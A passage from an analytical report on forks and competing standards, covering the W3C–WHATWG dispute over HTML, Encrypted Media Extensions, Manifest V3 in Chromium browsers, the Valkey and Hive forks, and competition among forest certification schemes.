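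W3C relaxed its rules in small steps. *Response from Jeff Jaffe on copyright* mentions the Community Groups W3C created in 2011, where developers could work on early ideas under a permissive licence. W3C's *Proposed Permissive Copyright Experiment in HTML Working Group* (2013) would have let the group use such a licence for add-ons to HTML, but not for HTML itself. In 2015 W3C adopted a licence that more explicitly allowed people outside W3C to publish experimental improvements, as Tantek explains in *Social Web WG first to adopt new @W3C Software & Document license*.

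### The browser makers reject DOM 4.1

The split reached a crisis over the Document Object Model (DOM), the set of functions that a page's code uses to read and change the page. A site uses the DOM, for example, to update a shopping basket without reloading. The WHATWG maintained a living standard for the DOM too, and W3C had its own version. In April 2018 W3C wanted to move that version, DOM 4.1, to Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which it invites browser makers to implement a specification.

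Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all opposed advancing DOM 4.1 to Candidate Recommendation. In *Google Formal Objection to CR Transition of DOM4.1*, henceproved wrote on Google's behalf that Chrome would not implement the specification as it stood, and that Google knew of no other browser that would. The text differed from the WHATWG's on how browsers deliver events to a page's code, among other things, and the shared test suite checked browsers against the WHATWG's rules. The working group had voted 14 to 12 in favour. Google didn't consider that a consensus, especially as the only argument in support had come from W3C's management.

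In an objection quoted by Lifehacker Australia, Apple pointed out that DOM 4.1 could never get past the stage it was about to enter. W3C had not marked any feature as at risk of removal, so every feature would need working implementations before the specification could advance, and no browser maker planned to implement it.

According to W3C, it had been discussing a partnership since December 2017, when the WHATWG adopted a patent policy and more formal working methods, so these objections didn't start the talks. But they probably weakened W3C's position. At a meeting in June 2018, a speaker acknowledged "bad blood" between the organisations and thought it would be hard to publish HTML 5.3 as a Recommendation in that climate (W3C (2018)). Later that year W3C stopped advancing the disputed specifications while it negotiated.

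### The agreement of May 2019

W3C and the WHATWG signed an agreement on 28 May 2019 (W3C, 2019). W3C dropped HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1, and the WHATWG became the main developer of the HTML and DOM standards. About every six months, the WHATWG publishes a snapshot called a Review Draft. W3C can endorse it as a Recommendation, and the document then carries both organisations' logos. W3C's members can propose changes, but they do so in the WHATWG's repositories.

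If W3C's members object to something in a draft, the agreement sets out how to handle it:

1. W3C's HTML group tries to settle the matter with the WHATWG's editors.
2. It takes the matter to the WHATWG's Steering Group, which consists of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.
3. It looks for a solution that leaves the main text alone, such as a separate extension.
4. Either side may ask W3C's Technical Architecture Group, a panel of web experts, for advice that neither has to follow.
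5. W3C's Director decides whether the objection is justified. If it is, W3C may refuse to endorse that draft, or endorse it with a companion document.
6. If the managers of both organisations still can't agree, W3C may publish a Recommendation that differs from the WHATWG's text, and the WHATWG may then end the agreement.

The last step lets W3C publish a different text, which the WHATWG's Creative Commons licence already allows anyone to do. The WHATWG's right to leave isn't special, since either organisation may leave for any reason with nine months' notice. Most of the terms aren't legally binding, and the agreement caps any direct damages at $1,000. In effect, the two organisations have stated in advance that a new fork would end their cooperation, and they rely on that prospect to prevent one.

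The side that wanted HTML to be forkable also won the argument about licences. W3C had refused for years to let others fork its HTML, but it now depends on a right to fork the WHATWG's. The joint drafts carry the WHATWG's licence, and W3C promised not to release them under another, except when it submits them to bodies such as ISO.

W3C hasn't used that right so far. W3C's *Call for Review* (2020) announced its endorsement of a WHATWG draft of the DOM, and W3C (2021) transferred six more specifications to the WHATWG, including Web IDL, the notation many other web standards use to define their functions. On its HTML page, W3C now directs readers to the WHATWG's text, which it says "obsoletes all other previously-published HTML specifications" (W3C).

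### Rescue or takeover?

There is a strong case that the fork rescued HTML. W3C's members had voted for a language that browser makers didn't want, and W3C later abandoned it. The WHATWG produced a text that matched what browsers did, and W3C built on that text. Without the fork, browser makers might have extended HTML separately, as they had in the 1990s, and web developers would have had to write different code for each browser. The fork is also the best example of Luis Villa's argument in *Forking and Standards* that a steward has to behave well if its members can leave.

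*Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (Tsai, 2019), a collection of reactions, includes critics who saw browser companies taking control. Laurie Voss thought W3C had merely admitted what happened years before, that the major browser makers decide what the web can do. He didn't think this was a big problem while the four companies were about equally powerful. Jen Simmons complained that HTML's editors had rejected many useful elements over the years, but that "a couple guys at Google" could now push one called "toast", for brief pop-up messages, because they wanted it.

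The toast element never became part of HTML, so at least in that case Google couldn't get its way alone. The WHATWG expects browser makers to commit to a feature before it enters the standard, which prevents one company from writing its private plans into the text. The four browser companies can still ignore everyone else if they act together. Accessibility groups, publishers and makers of other software used to vote on HTML's text at W3C. They can still comment, and W3C can withhold its endorsement on their behalf, but the four companies have the final say over the living standard.

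The two readings seem compatible to me: the fork rescued HTML, and formal control of it became narrower. Whether this is capture depends on whether the companies shape the standard to serve their own interests and whether W3C's wider membership would have stopped them.

### Encrypted Media Extensions

W3C's wider membership had a chance to stop the browser makers in 2017, over a specification that the WHATWG didn't control. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) lets a web page play copy-protected video. A service such as Netflix sends encrypted video, and a decryption module in the browser requests a key. The page's code passes the request to the service's licence server and brings the key back to the module, which decrypts the video without letting the page copy it. W3C standardised the messages between page and module, but the module is usually secret, proprietary software.

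The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), then a W3C member, objected. US law restricts breaking copy protection even for otherwise lawful purposes, so a researcher who looked for security flaws in a module might risk a lawsuit. EFF proposed that W3C's members promise not to sue people for security research or for making video accessible to disabled users. The members didn't agree on such a promise, and W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved EME without it. EFF appealed, which forced a vote, and the members backed EME 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions. W3C published EME in September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

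Hickson took this as evidence that W3C was the captured body. He argued in comments to The Register that W3C's main goal was to keep large companies paying their membership fees; the forum user robzilla quoted the comments in a reply to tangor's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla kick W3C nerds to the curb* (2018). His point is weaker than it sounds, because Google and Microsoft, two of the companies that control the WHATWG, were getting what they wanted from W3C as well. People from both companies edited the EME specification with someone from Netflix.

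W3C's broad membership gave EFF a hearing and a recorded vote, which it wouldn't have had at the WHATWG. But a vote against EME probably couldn't have kept it off the web, because all four browser makers had shipped a form of it by 2015, two years before the vote. No standards body had required Mozilla to add it. Mozilla disliked the technology but feared that Firefox users would switch browsers to watch films, so competition led it to weaken a protection it wanted to keep.

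The right to fork wouldn't have helped EFF, because a promise to researchers in its own version of EME would have bound only the companies that chose to sign it. EME also created a new gatekeeper for people who fork browsers, since a new browser needs a licence for a decryption module to play most commercial video. Google owns Widevine, the module that Chrome uses.

### Manifest V3 and the browsers built on Chromium

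Google didn't need a vote for its next disputed change. Chrome is built on Chromium, an open-source browser that Google leads and anyone may fork. Microsoft Edge, Opera, Vivaldi and Brave are also built on Chromium, and all accept extensions, small programs that add functions such as ad blocking. Each extension has a manifest, a file that describes the extension and lists what it may do. The manifest's version determines which browser functions the extension can use.

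Manifest V2 let an ad blocker pause every request a page made, examine it with its own code and cancel it. Under Manifest V3, the blocker normally gives the browser a list of rules in advance, and the browser does the blocking. Google also stopped extensions from loading code that wasn't in the package it had reviewed, which even Vivaldi's *Manifest v3 update* calls good for security. Critics suspected that Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, was glad to limit ad blockers.

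The best evidence so far suggests that Google hasn't crippled ad blockers, whether or not it wanted to. Lukic and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Privacy vs. Profit*, ran the old and new versions of four popular ad blockers on samples of websites that carry advertising. They found no statistically significant drop in ad or tracker blocking, and some of the new versions blocked slightly more trackers. That doesn't prove the versions are equal, and average blocking rates reveal little about the detailed controls that some users of the ad blocker uBlock Origin valued.

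According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome stopped running V2 extensions for all ordinary users in July 2025, and Google planned to remove the last of them from its store on 31 August 2026. It also began deleting the supporting code from Chromium. Google engineer Devlin Cronin, quoted in Neowin's *Google Chrome is killing all uBlock Origin bypasses*, said the old code was complex and a security risk. He added that other browsers could continue to support V2, but Google wouldn't keep the code in Chromium as an option they could turn on.

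The other browser makers had made only limited promises. Vivaldi said it would keep V2 only as long as it remained in Chromium, which Vivaldi expected to be until June 2025. Opera promised support for as long as it was "technically reasonable". In June 2026 Opera told Neowin that its position was unchanged, but it had already closed its store to new V2 extensions and planned to withdraw most of the less popular ones. uBlock Origin's developer said that an update he had submitted to Opera weeks earlier was still waiting for review, and letting an extension run without updates is poor support, particularly for a privacy tool.

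Microsoft kept V2 in Edge about a year longer than Google kept it in Chrome. In August 2026 it announced that it would turn off V2 extensions for consumers by the end of the year and for businesses in early 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). The next month, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Microsoft is reportedly testing the shutdown of Manifest V2 extensions* that an early test version of Edge was already disabling them for some users. Microsoft counted only 58 V2 extensions in its store with meaningful use, and all but three already had a V3 version.

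Brave had the strongest reason to hold out because it sells itself on privacy, but in 2026 it turned off most V2 extensions. In *Some extensions suddenly turned off because they are "no longer supported"*, a Brave employee told an angry user that the company was "not doing this electively". To keep general V2 support, Brave would have had to restore the deleted code and adapt it to each new version of Chromium, and it didn't have enough developers. Brave instead hosts a few V2 extensions itself and keeps those working. A user counted four in July, including uBlock Origin and NoScript (*Another comment about Brave's support for certain Manifest V2 extensions* (2026)).

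### Why upkeep pulls forks back

Before Google deleted the code, a Chromium fork could support V2 with almost no extra work. Afterwards, each new version required more work. Suppose that two developers need three days to refit the old code to each new version, and that 13 versions come out in a year. Together they would spend 78 working days a year on it. If Google then rewrites neighbouring parts of Chromium and the job takes twice as long, they would spend 156 days, with no added benefit to users. These numbers are invented, but the actual workload is about the same for a browser with five million users as for one with 500 million, so small forks do far more work per user to be different.

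Size alone doesn't determine whether a supplier keeps a protection, though. Microsoft could easily have afforded the developers, but it had little to gain because so few extensions were affected. Brave had more to gain, despite having less money. In the earlier rule for when a supplier drops a protection, k, the saving from dropping it, rose suddenly for both companies, and only Brave had enough at stake with its users to keep part of the protection.

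A fork could avoid the refitting by no longer taking changes from Chromium, but then it would miss Google's constant security fixes. Google could do something similar with BoringSSL because a TLS library is small enough for one company to maintain. A modern browser is so large that even Microsoft gave up its own engine and moved Edge to Chromium.

The forks have kept more freedom in the parts they write themselves. Brave, Opera and Vivaldi have built-in ad blockers that don't need Google's extension functions, so their users can keep much of the protection after Manifest V2 is gone. Firefox, which isn't a fork of Chromium, still supports both Manifest V2 and V3. Its separate engine has made it a more dependable option than a Chromium fork for people who want the old extensions in full.

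## Forks made to escape an owner: Valkey and Hive

Browsers built on Chromium still depend on Google for most of their code, but the founders of Valkey and Hive wanted to get away from an owner altogether. Valkey is a fork of the database Redis, and Hive is a fork of Steem, a blockchain with a social network built on it. Neither is a safety standard, but both are direct tests of whether the freedom to fork can stop one party from controlling something many others depend on.

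### Redis changes its licence

Redis is a program that keeps data in a computer's main memory, which is much faster to read than a disk. Websites use it to store login sessions and shopping baskets, for example. Its owner, a company also called Redis, published the code until 2024 under the BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it.

On 20 March 2024 the company announced that version 7.4 and later would be released under a choice of two stricter licences. One forbids selling Redis as a hosted service. The other allows it only if the seller publishes all the software that runs the service, including backup and monitoring tools. In practice, large cloud companies would have to negotiate a paid licence. Redis (2024) said that most of its commercial sales went through those cloud companies, which it accused of turning its investment into a commodity.

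Redis had to compete with cloud companies that sold hosted versions of its program, but those companies had also helped to write it. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project. In the year before the new licences, 12 outsiders with at least five commits each made 54% of all commits to Redis, and six employees made 28%. The employees added far more lines of code, though Foster notes that a few very large changes inflated that figure. The outsiders worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. In the six months after the licences changed, no outsider made five or more commits.

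### Who built Valkey and who uses it

The company couldn't withdraw the BSD licence from versions it had already released. Eight days after the announcement, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects, launched Valkey from the code of Redis 7.2.4. The Linux Foundation (2024) named Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap as supporters. They mainly contributed their engineers' time. By Foster's count, 29 people from 10 companies contributed regularly in the first six months, and 18 of them had previously worked on Redis.

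Some of them had been unhappy for a while. Amazon had offered Redis a feature that shows which parts of a database are busiest, and Redis had turned it down. According to Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance*, the feature was one of the first Valkey accepted, and Redis later built something similar.

Valkey has remained active since. *Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025) found that Valkey's monthly contributors rose from 18 to 49 in 18 months, and that in 2025 developers proposed about 80 changes a month to Valkey and 42 to Redis. Visser's employer, Percona, sells support for Valkey. RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients include Amazon and Google, found a narrower lead in *Two Years of Valkey* (2026). Valkey had slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of the previous year, and its lead in active contributors was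 usually less than ten.

It is harder to tell how many people use Valkey. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports 100 million downloads through the software service Docker and tens of thousands of Amazon customers who have switched. But automated systems often download the same program repeatedly. In a summer 2026 survey by JetBrains and the Django Software Foundation, 53% of users of Django, a toolkit for building websites, used Redis to store temporary data and 7% used Valkey. Some of the 53% may actually be running Valkey, since the same code can connect to either.

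Percona's *Key-Value Stores* overstates a survey result when it advertises that the new licences are driving 75% of organisations to evaluate Valkey. In the underlying report, Percona's *Adoption Trends Through a Valkey Lens*, that figure covers only respondents who were already thinking of leaving Redis. Of all 151 respondents, 67% still used Redis.

Large institutions are still moving to Valkey, though. In November 2026 Cloud.gov, a hosting platform for US government agencies, told its Redis users to switch by 15 January 2027, according to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026).

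### Did the fork bring Redis back to open source?

In May 2025 Redis added a third licence option, the AGPL. It is a recognised open-source licence, but anyone who offers a modified version over a network must publish the modifications. The obvious explanation is that Valkey forced the company to retreat.

The company's chief executive gave a different account in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025). He wrote that the 2024 licence change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had damaged relations with the Redis community. He had an interest in presenting the departure of his main contributors as intended. Redis's creator, who blogs as antirez and had returned to the company a few months earlier, wrote that colleagues had been arguing for the AGPL since before the change. He thought the stricter licence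 had failed because the software community never accepted it as open.

Two similar cases weaken the link between a strong fork and an owner's return to open licensing. Elastic, the maker of the search engine Elasticsearch, restricted its licence in 2021 and added the open-source AGPL in August 2024. Its fork, OpenSearch, came from Amazon alone, and RedMonk judged that it had done little to reduce Elasticsearch's popularity. HashiCorp restricted the licence of its tool Terraform in August 2023. Several companies backed a fork called OpenTofu, but Terraform was still under the restrictive licence a year later.

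Valkey probably helped the people inside Redis who already wanted the AGPL, so the fork was at most a contributing cause of the switch. Once Amazon and Google could offer Valkey to their customers, the strict licence had little chance of earning fees from those companies, and it still put off everyone else.

The versions haven't merged either. Redis can copy Valkey's BSD code, but Valkey can't take Redis's AGPL code without giving up its own licence terms. Redis also still requires contributors to sign an agreement that would let the company change the licence again.

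### Amazon's share of Valkey

Amazon is the largest contributor to Valkey. In Foster's figures for the first six months, its employees made 149 of the 441 commits by regular contributors, or 34%. The next largest share, 21%, came from one person at Tencent. By 2026 RedMonk counted 30 contributors from Amazon and at least three each from Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google.

By the same calculation, Redis's owner made 164 of 483 commits in the year before the licence change, which is also 34%. By this measure, it did no more of the regular work than Amazon does on Valkey. It could change the licence because it owned the project and had the legal rights to do so. Amazon has no such rights over Valkey, because the Linux Foundation hosts the project and a committee from several companies makes the technical decisions.

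Amazon still has much influence over Valkey. It could move its engineers to other work, and the remaining companies might struggle to replace them. The BSD licence also lets Amazon keep its best improvements for its own service, as it did for years with features that Redis had turned down. Valkey replaced one owner with several participants, mostly very large companies. The small users who also disliked the new licence have gained a free program but not much say in it.

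### How Justin Sun took control of Steem

Token holders control Steem, a public ledger that many computers copy and update together. The website Steemit uses the ledger to pay people in tokens for popular posts. Token holders elect the operators, called witnesses, who add entries to the ledger and decide which version of the software to run. The 20 candidates with the most votes hold permanent seats, and one more seat rotates among the runners-up.

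Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has locked up. A holder can vote for up to 30 candidates and gives each of them the full weight of those tokens. Suppose a buyer owns 30 million of 100 million tokens and gives 30 million votes to each of 20 candidates. If the owners of 28 million other tokens vote together for other candidates, each of those candidates gets only 28 million votes, and the buyer wins all 20 seats with less than a third of the tokens. If holders had to divide their weight among candidates, the opponents could give 2.8 million votes to each of ten candidates and win about half the seats.

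Researchers had noticed the weakness. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that the witness seats rarely changed hands and that a few large holders might control them. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) traced 892,426 blocks (batches of new entries) to the holders whose votes had elected the witnesses, and found that a few large holders accounted for most of the blocks.

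In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind the website. The purchase included tokens the company had created for itself when Steem began. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on projects governed by token votes, puts them at 30% of the supply, though other accounts say closer to 20%. Steemit had said it would spend these tokens on developing the network, and it had not used them to elect witnesses. The witnesses didn't trust Sun to do the same, so they installed software that froze his tokens.

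On 2 March three cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up their customers' tokens and voted for Sun's candidates. With those votes, Sun replaced all 20 elected witnesses, and the new ones lifted the freeze. Binance later said it had thought it was supporting a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes, but Steem released locked tokens only in weekly instalments over 13 weeks, so some customers had to wait for their money. The old witnesses won back several seats, but not enough to run the network without Sun's agreement.

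### Hive copies the ledger without Sun's tokens

On 20 March 2020 Sun's opponents started Hive. They copied Steem's software and ledger, including its accounts, posts and balances. Someone with 100 STEEM kept them and also received 100 HIVE. The HIVE that would have gone to Sun's company went into a fund for developing Hive. The founders also excluded some accounts that had supported Sun's candidates, though their owners could ask Hive's voters to reverse this.

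Hive had to leave out Sun's tokens to escape his control, because an exact copy of the ledger would have given him the same votes on Hive as on Steem. Hive's developers later added a 30-day wait before newly locked tokens could vote for witnesses. An exchange can no longer swing an election overnight, but a buyer willing to wait could still do what Sun did.

Sun kept every STEEM he had bought, and nobody owed him a share of a new network, so critics of the fork seem to overstate their case when they say that Hive's founders expropriated him. The earlier freeze is harder to defend, because the witnesses stopped him from using property on the original network, partly to protect their own seats. It was also unfair to exclude ordinary holders because of how they had voted. But Steem's new leadership went further in May 2020, when its witnesses seized about 23.6 million STEEM from 64 accounts,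 many of which belonged to opponents of the takeover.

Both networks survived. Many of Steem's developers and most of its active writers moved to Hive, while Steemit kept the better-known website and a community of its own. By the end of 2021, a HIVE token was worth more than twice as much as a STEEM token, though both have since lost most of their value. Hive also had far more transactions than Steem in that period, but many came from one card game, Splinterlands, which had also moved from Steem, so transaction counts overstate how much of the social network moved.

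### How common such escapes are

Most projects whose owners restrict the licence don't get a lasting fork. Foster lists about 18 projects that have switched to licences that aren't open source since 2018, and finds five sustained forks, which came from only three companies' licence changes. But when the owner of XFree86, graphics software for Unix-like systems, changed its licence in 2004, companies and developers moved to a fork called X.org and the original died out.

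Valkey and Hive both still coexist with their originals, which was the most common outcome in Robles and González-Barahona's survey. But RedMonk writes that forks typically decline soon after they begin. The two may be describing different groups of forks, since the survey favoured well-known ones. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) describes the survey and similar studies as qualitative and narrowly focused. Nobody seems to have a good count of forks made to escape an owner that failed before they became known.

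One fork that failed was Redict, which DeVault offered as a non-commercial alternative within days of the licence change (*Redict is an independent, copyleft fork of Redis®*, 2024). It started from the same version of Redis as Valkey, but under a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes. *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (Linuxiac, 2026) reports that DeVault closed it in November 2026 because it hadn't built a sustainable community, and that he advised its users to move to Valkey.

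### What a credible exit takes

| | Valkey | Redict | Hive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to copy | BSD code | BSD code | public code and ledger |
| People to maintain it | former Redis contributors | too few | former Steem developers |
| Users who can move | same commands as Redis 7.2 | same commands as Redis 7.2 | accounts copied automatically |
| Money | salaries from large companies | no large corporate backer | its own tokens |

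Redict and Valkey started from the same code and were equally easy to migrate to, so the legal right to copy can't explain why only Valkey lasted. Valkey had maintainers whose employers paid them to continue. Valkey's success also hurt Redict, because people who leave an owner have good reason to choose the same fork, as the compatibility benefit in Simcoe and Watson's model would suggest.

Money can partly make up for a lack of experienced people. None of the 31 regular contributors to OpenTofu in its first year had worked on Terraform. Ten of them worked for one company, Spacelift, and those ten wrote more than half of the new lines of code.

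Switching to a fork is easiest when the fork is made and may get harder later. Valkey runs programs written for Redis 7.2, but not necessarily those that use newer Redis features. LibreSSL lost most of its Linux users because of a similar incompatibility. Valkey is in a stronger position than LibreSSL because the largest cloud companies offer it to their customers. The WHATWG had similar support, since it could rely on browser makers to follow its specification.

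The credible threat of a fork didn't deter any of these owners. Redis changed its licence although its main outside contributors worked for some of the richest companies in the world. HashiCorp had a clearer warning before OpenTofu existed, when more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported a manifesto asking it to restore the open licence, but it refused. Villa's argument works only if the steward wants its members to stay. The members who could most easily leave Redis and HashiCorp were competitors, whom the companies may not have minded losing.

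## Rival forest certificates: competition over a costly standard

Valkey attracted Redis users because their programs could run on it unchanged. Compatibility matters much less to a forest owner who changes certificates, because the trees and planks stay the same. A forest certificate states that wood came from a forest whose managers followed certain rules, such as how much they can cut and how they must treat rare species and workers. Following the rules costs money, and buyers can't tell from the wood whether the managers followed them.

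This report includes forests among cases that otherwise concern software because many safety standards have the same problem. Two certified forests gain little from using the same scheme, so c, the compatibility benefit in the earlier rule for when a weaker variant is worthwhile, is small. It is above zero because a product can carry the label of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), the oldest large scheme, only if every company along its supply chain is also certified. A sawmill with FSC customers therefore needs FSC suppliers.

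The FSC's rivals show how standards compete when anyone may offer an alternative and there is almost no technical reason for the versions to stay compatible. They are not forks, because they wrote their own standards instead of copying the FSC's text.

### Choosing a certifier

A company that wants a certificate can often choose its certifier. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but buyers trust its approval more. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse this trade-off in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*.

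Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a simple version of the model. A buyer's benefit from the product is

U = a + b + c

Here a is the appeal that everyone can see, b is quality that only the certifier can discover, and c is any concession the supplier makes, such as a lower price. (This c has nothing to do with compatibility.) Buyers accept the product if they expect U to be at least zero. The certifier approves it if

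U + απ ≥ 0

where π is the supplier's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives to that profit. A strict certifier has a low α.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that b is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, that the supplier earns 8 if buyers accept the product, and that the supplier makes no concessions.

| | Strong product, lenient certifier | Weak product, lenient certifier | Weak product, strict certifier |
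|---|---|---|---|
| Visible appeal (a) | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| Weight on profit (α) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Approved if b is at least | −6 | −2 | 2 |
| Chance of approval | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Average b if approved | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Benefit buyers expect | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Supplier's expected profit | 6.4 | 0 | 3.2 |

The weak product would pass the lenient certifier more often, but buyers would ignore the approval. Its supplier therefore does better with the strict certifier, even though the product fails there more than half the time.

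A supplier can offer buyers a concession in place of some strictness. If the weak product's supplier cuts its price by 2, buyers will accept the lenient certifier's approval, and the supplier earns 6 with a probability of 60%, or 3.6 on average. The strong product's supplier has no reason to cut its price, because it would then earn only 6 even if approval were certain. In the general model, where each further concession costs the supplier more than the last, suppliers of weaker products both make larger concessions and choose stricter certifiers.

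So a lenient certifier isn't necessarily a sign of bad products. Its customers may be the suppliers whose products need the least checking.

### The test on standards bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested these ideas on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body out of four on how far it favoured the companies that sponsor technologies, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority, and being founded after the median year, 1995. A separate score counted the concessions each body demanded, such as free patent licences and binding settlement of disputes.

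The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, so bodies that were friendlier to sponsors tended to demand less. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 points for sponsor-friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the others. Sponsor-friendly bodies were also more common in mature fields, which fits the model if mature technologies appeal more to users.

The link between the scores was weaker where a body had few competitors. Chiao and colleagues had expected this. A lenient body with little competition may have to demand large concessions to be believed, while a strict one may ask for little to attract strong technologies.

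The results fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that companies write easy rules for the bodies they control. The scores are crude measures of patent terms and voting rules at a single point in time, and no part of the test concerns safety.

### When competition weakens a standard

The model assumes that buyers know how strict each certifier is and care about what it checks. If either assumption fails, a lenient certificate may sell as well as a strict one, and suppliers have good reason to choose the cheapest. Both assumptions are doubtful in forestry. Few shoppers know how the labels' rules differ, and the loss of a rare bird in a distant forest doesn't affect the quality of the table they buy.

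Good evidence of this problem comes from within the FSC. The FSC writes the rules but leaves the audits to competing companies, and forest managers choose and pay their own auditor. All auditors award the same label, so buyers can't tell a strict audit from a lenient one. Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, studied FSC-certified forests in the Americas and large parts of Asia between 2015 and 2019, using more than 6,000 yearly observations. After allowing for differences between forests, she estimated that the most lenient auditor reported only about a third as many violations as the strictest. Forest managers were willing to pay over $4,000 more, about 40% of the average fee, for an auditor that reported one standard deviation fewer violations.

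Nobody can observe the true number of violations, so these estimates depend on Isman's statistical model. But they suggest that the same written standard can offer very different protection depending on who checks compliance.

The effect of competition also depends on whether a seller can hold several certificates at once. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) shows that a certifier wants to appear accurate enough to attract good sellers but not so accurate that it scares off bad ones. If each seller can hold only one certificate, good sellers choose the more accurate certifier, and competition makes certifiers stricter. If sellers can hold several, the certifiers share the same customers and each has a reason to be laxer. Some forests hold certificates from two schemes, so competition may do less to keep forestry schemes strict than it first appears.

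### The FSC and its industry-backed rivals

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Environmental groups, companies and foundations launched the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) the following year. According to Overdevest and Zeitlin (2012), in *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime*, environmental, social and economic interests each have a third of the votes, and within each group members from richer and poorer countries have equal weight. Changes to the rules need a two-thirds majority, so neither timber companies nor any other group can loosen them alone.

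Forest companies could go elsewhere, as the banks did when they turned to ETSI after the IETF refused them. Within two years of the FSC's launch, the American Forest and Paper Association, the US industry's trade group, started what became the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Its first principles took up less than a page and were followed by three pages of suggested measures. It didn't require outside audits or public reports, and environmental groups had no part in writing it.

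European forest owners backed another rival, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). It dates from 1999 and endorses national schemes (PROFOR, 2013). PEFC later endorsed SFI.

The industry schemes enrolled land much faster than the FSC. By 2003, auditors had certified about 95 million acres in North America under the SFI, compared with about 17 million acres in the United States and Canada under the FSC. Overdevest and Zeitlin write that progressive firms, and firms already subject to strict laws, tended to join the FSC, while many large companies and small landowners joined competitors with weaker standards.

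SFI changed its rules five times between 1998 and 2002, narrowing what had looked like a lasting split between a strict standard and a lax one. It introduced independent audits and made some performance measures compulsory. The trade association also handed control to a separate 15-member board, with seats divided equally among industry, conservation groups, and a third group made up of academics, loggers, small landowners and others in forestry.

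### What pushed the weaker schemes upward

The pressure began when campaigners targeted shops. The British home-improvement chain B&Q, facing protests over tropical hardwood, found 25 different sustainability claims on its own shelves. Some of the suppliers that made them couldn't say which country their wood came from. B&Q decided to favour FSC wood and eventually replaced most of its suppliers. IKEA set up a four-level system for its suppliers and at first accepted only FSC certification for the top level.

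The American chain Home Depot announced a preference for FSC wood "or equivalent". SFI and PEFC could therefore aim to be accepted as equivalent to FSC. The wording also suited retailers, because there wasn't enough FSC wood to fill their shelves. In the early 2000s, FSC wood made up only about 3% of the wood available in the United States, where Home Depot bought most of its supply.

Overdevest and Zeitlin call the resulting process "benchmarking for equivalence". Retailers, government purchasing offices and industry associations compared the schemes in public, under pressure from environmental groups, and each scheme had to justify or revise its rules. The industry schemes became stricter, and the FSC made certification cheaper and more practical. Overdevest and Zeitlin think that without these comparisons, competition could easily have become a race to the bottom.

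The history makes a convincing case that outside comparisons mattered, since they explain why SFI tightened its rules when it already led in certified acreage. But the history can't show what would have happened without them, because it covers only one industry, in which campaigns, purchasing rules and new laws all arrived within a few years.

Public law is the main competing explanation. *Setting the bar* compares specific forest rules in 47 jurisdictions and finds that private standards are consistent with the differences between public policies. A scheme may therefore look strict in one country mainly because the law there is strict. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) argue in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* that researchers had paid too little attention to how governments help private schemes work. Zeitlin (2020) reports that the FSC and PEFC later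 revised their standards to meet laws against illegal timber.

Government buyers also checked a scheme less closely once they trusted it. In 2010 the British government's timber advisers stopped separately reviewing national standards that PEFC had endorsed. TTJ, a timber trade publication, presents this as proof of PEFC's quality, but the change also replaced an outside check on each national scheme with PEFC's own endorsement.

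### Stricter on paper

Some of the tightening of standards may have been cosmetic. SFI began with a page of voluntary principles, so almost any revision would have improved it. Its best-documented changes concern who writes the rules and who checks compliance. These are real gains, because companies can easily ignore a rule that nobody checks, but they don't determine how many trees a company may cut.

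McDermott, Cashore and Noah (2008), in *Differences that 'matter'?*, compare standards by both policy approach and the environmental threshold each sets. Suppose one scheme requires a written plan for protecting streams, while another bans logging within 30 metres of them. Auditors can check both requirements, but a company could satisfy the first with a plan that leaves only a five-metre strip unlogged. A reader who counted topics or compulsory clauses would rate the two schemes equally.

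By this measure, a scheme could add dozens of requirements without requiring companies to leave more trees standing. A cheaper FSC certificate is also ambiguous, since the saving could come from simpler paperwork or from easier rules. Only a clause-by-clause comparison of the thresholds would show how far the schemes converged.

The schemes remained some distance apart on key issues, as Overdevest and Zeitlin acknowledge. Even environmental groups that welcomed SFI's reforms didn't accept it as equal to the FSC. Isman, citing lawyers, forest scientists and campaign groups, still describes the FSC's standard as the most demanding. Of the two global schemes, only the FSC publishes its audit results, which makes PEFC's enforcement much harder for outsiders to judge.

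### Effects in the forests

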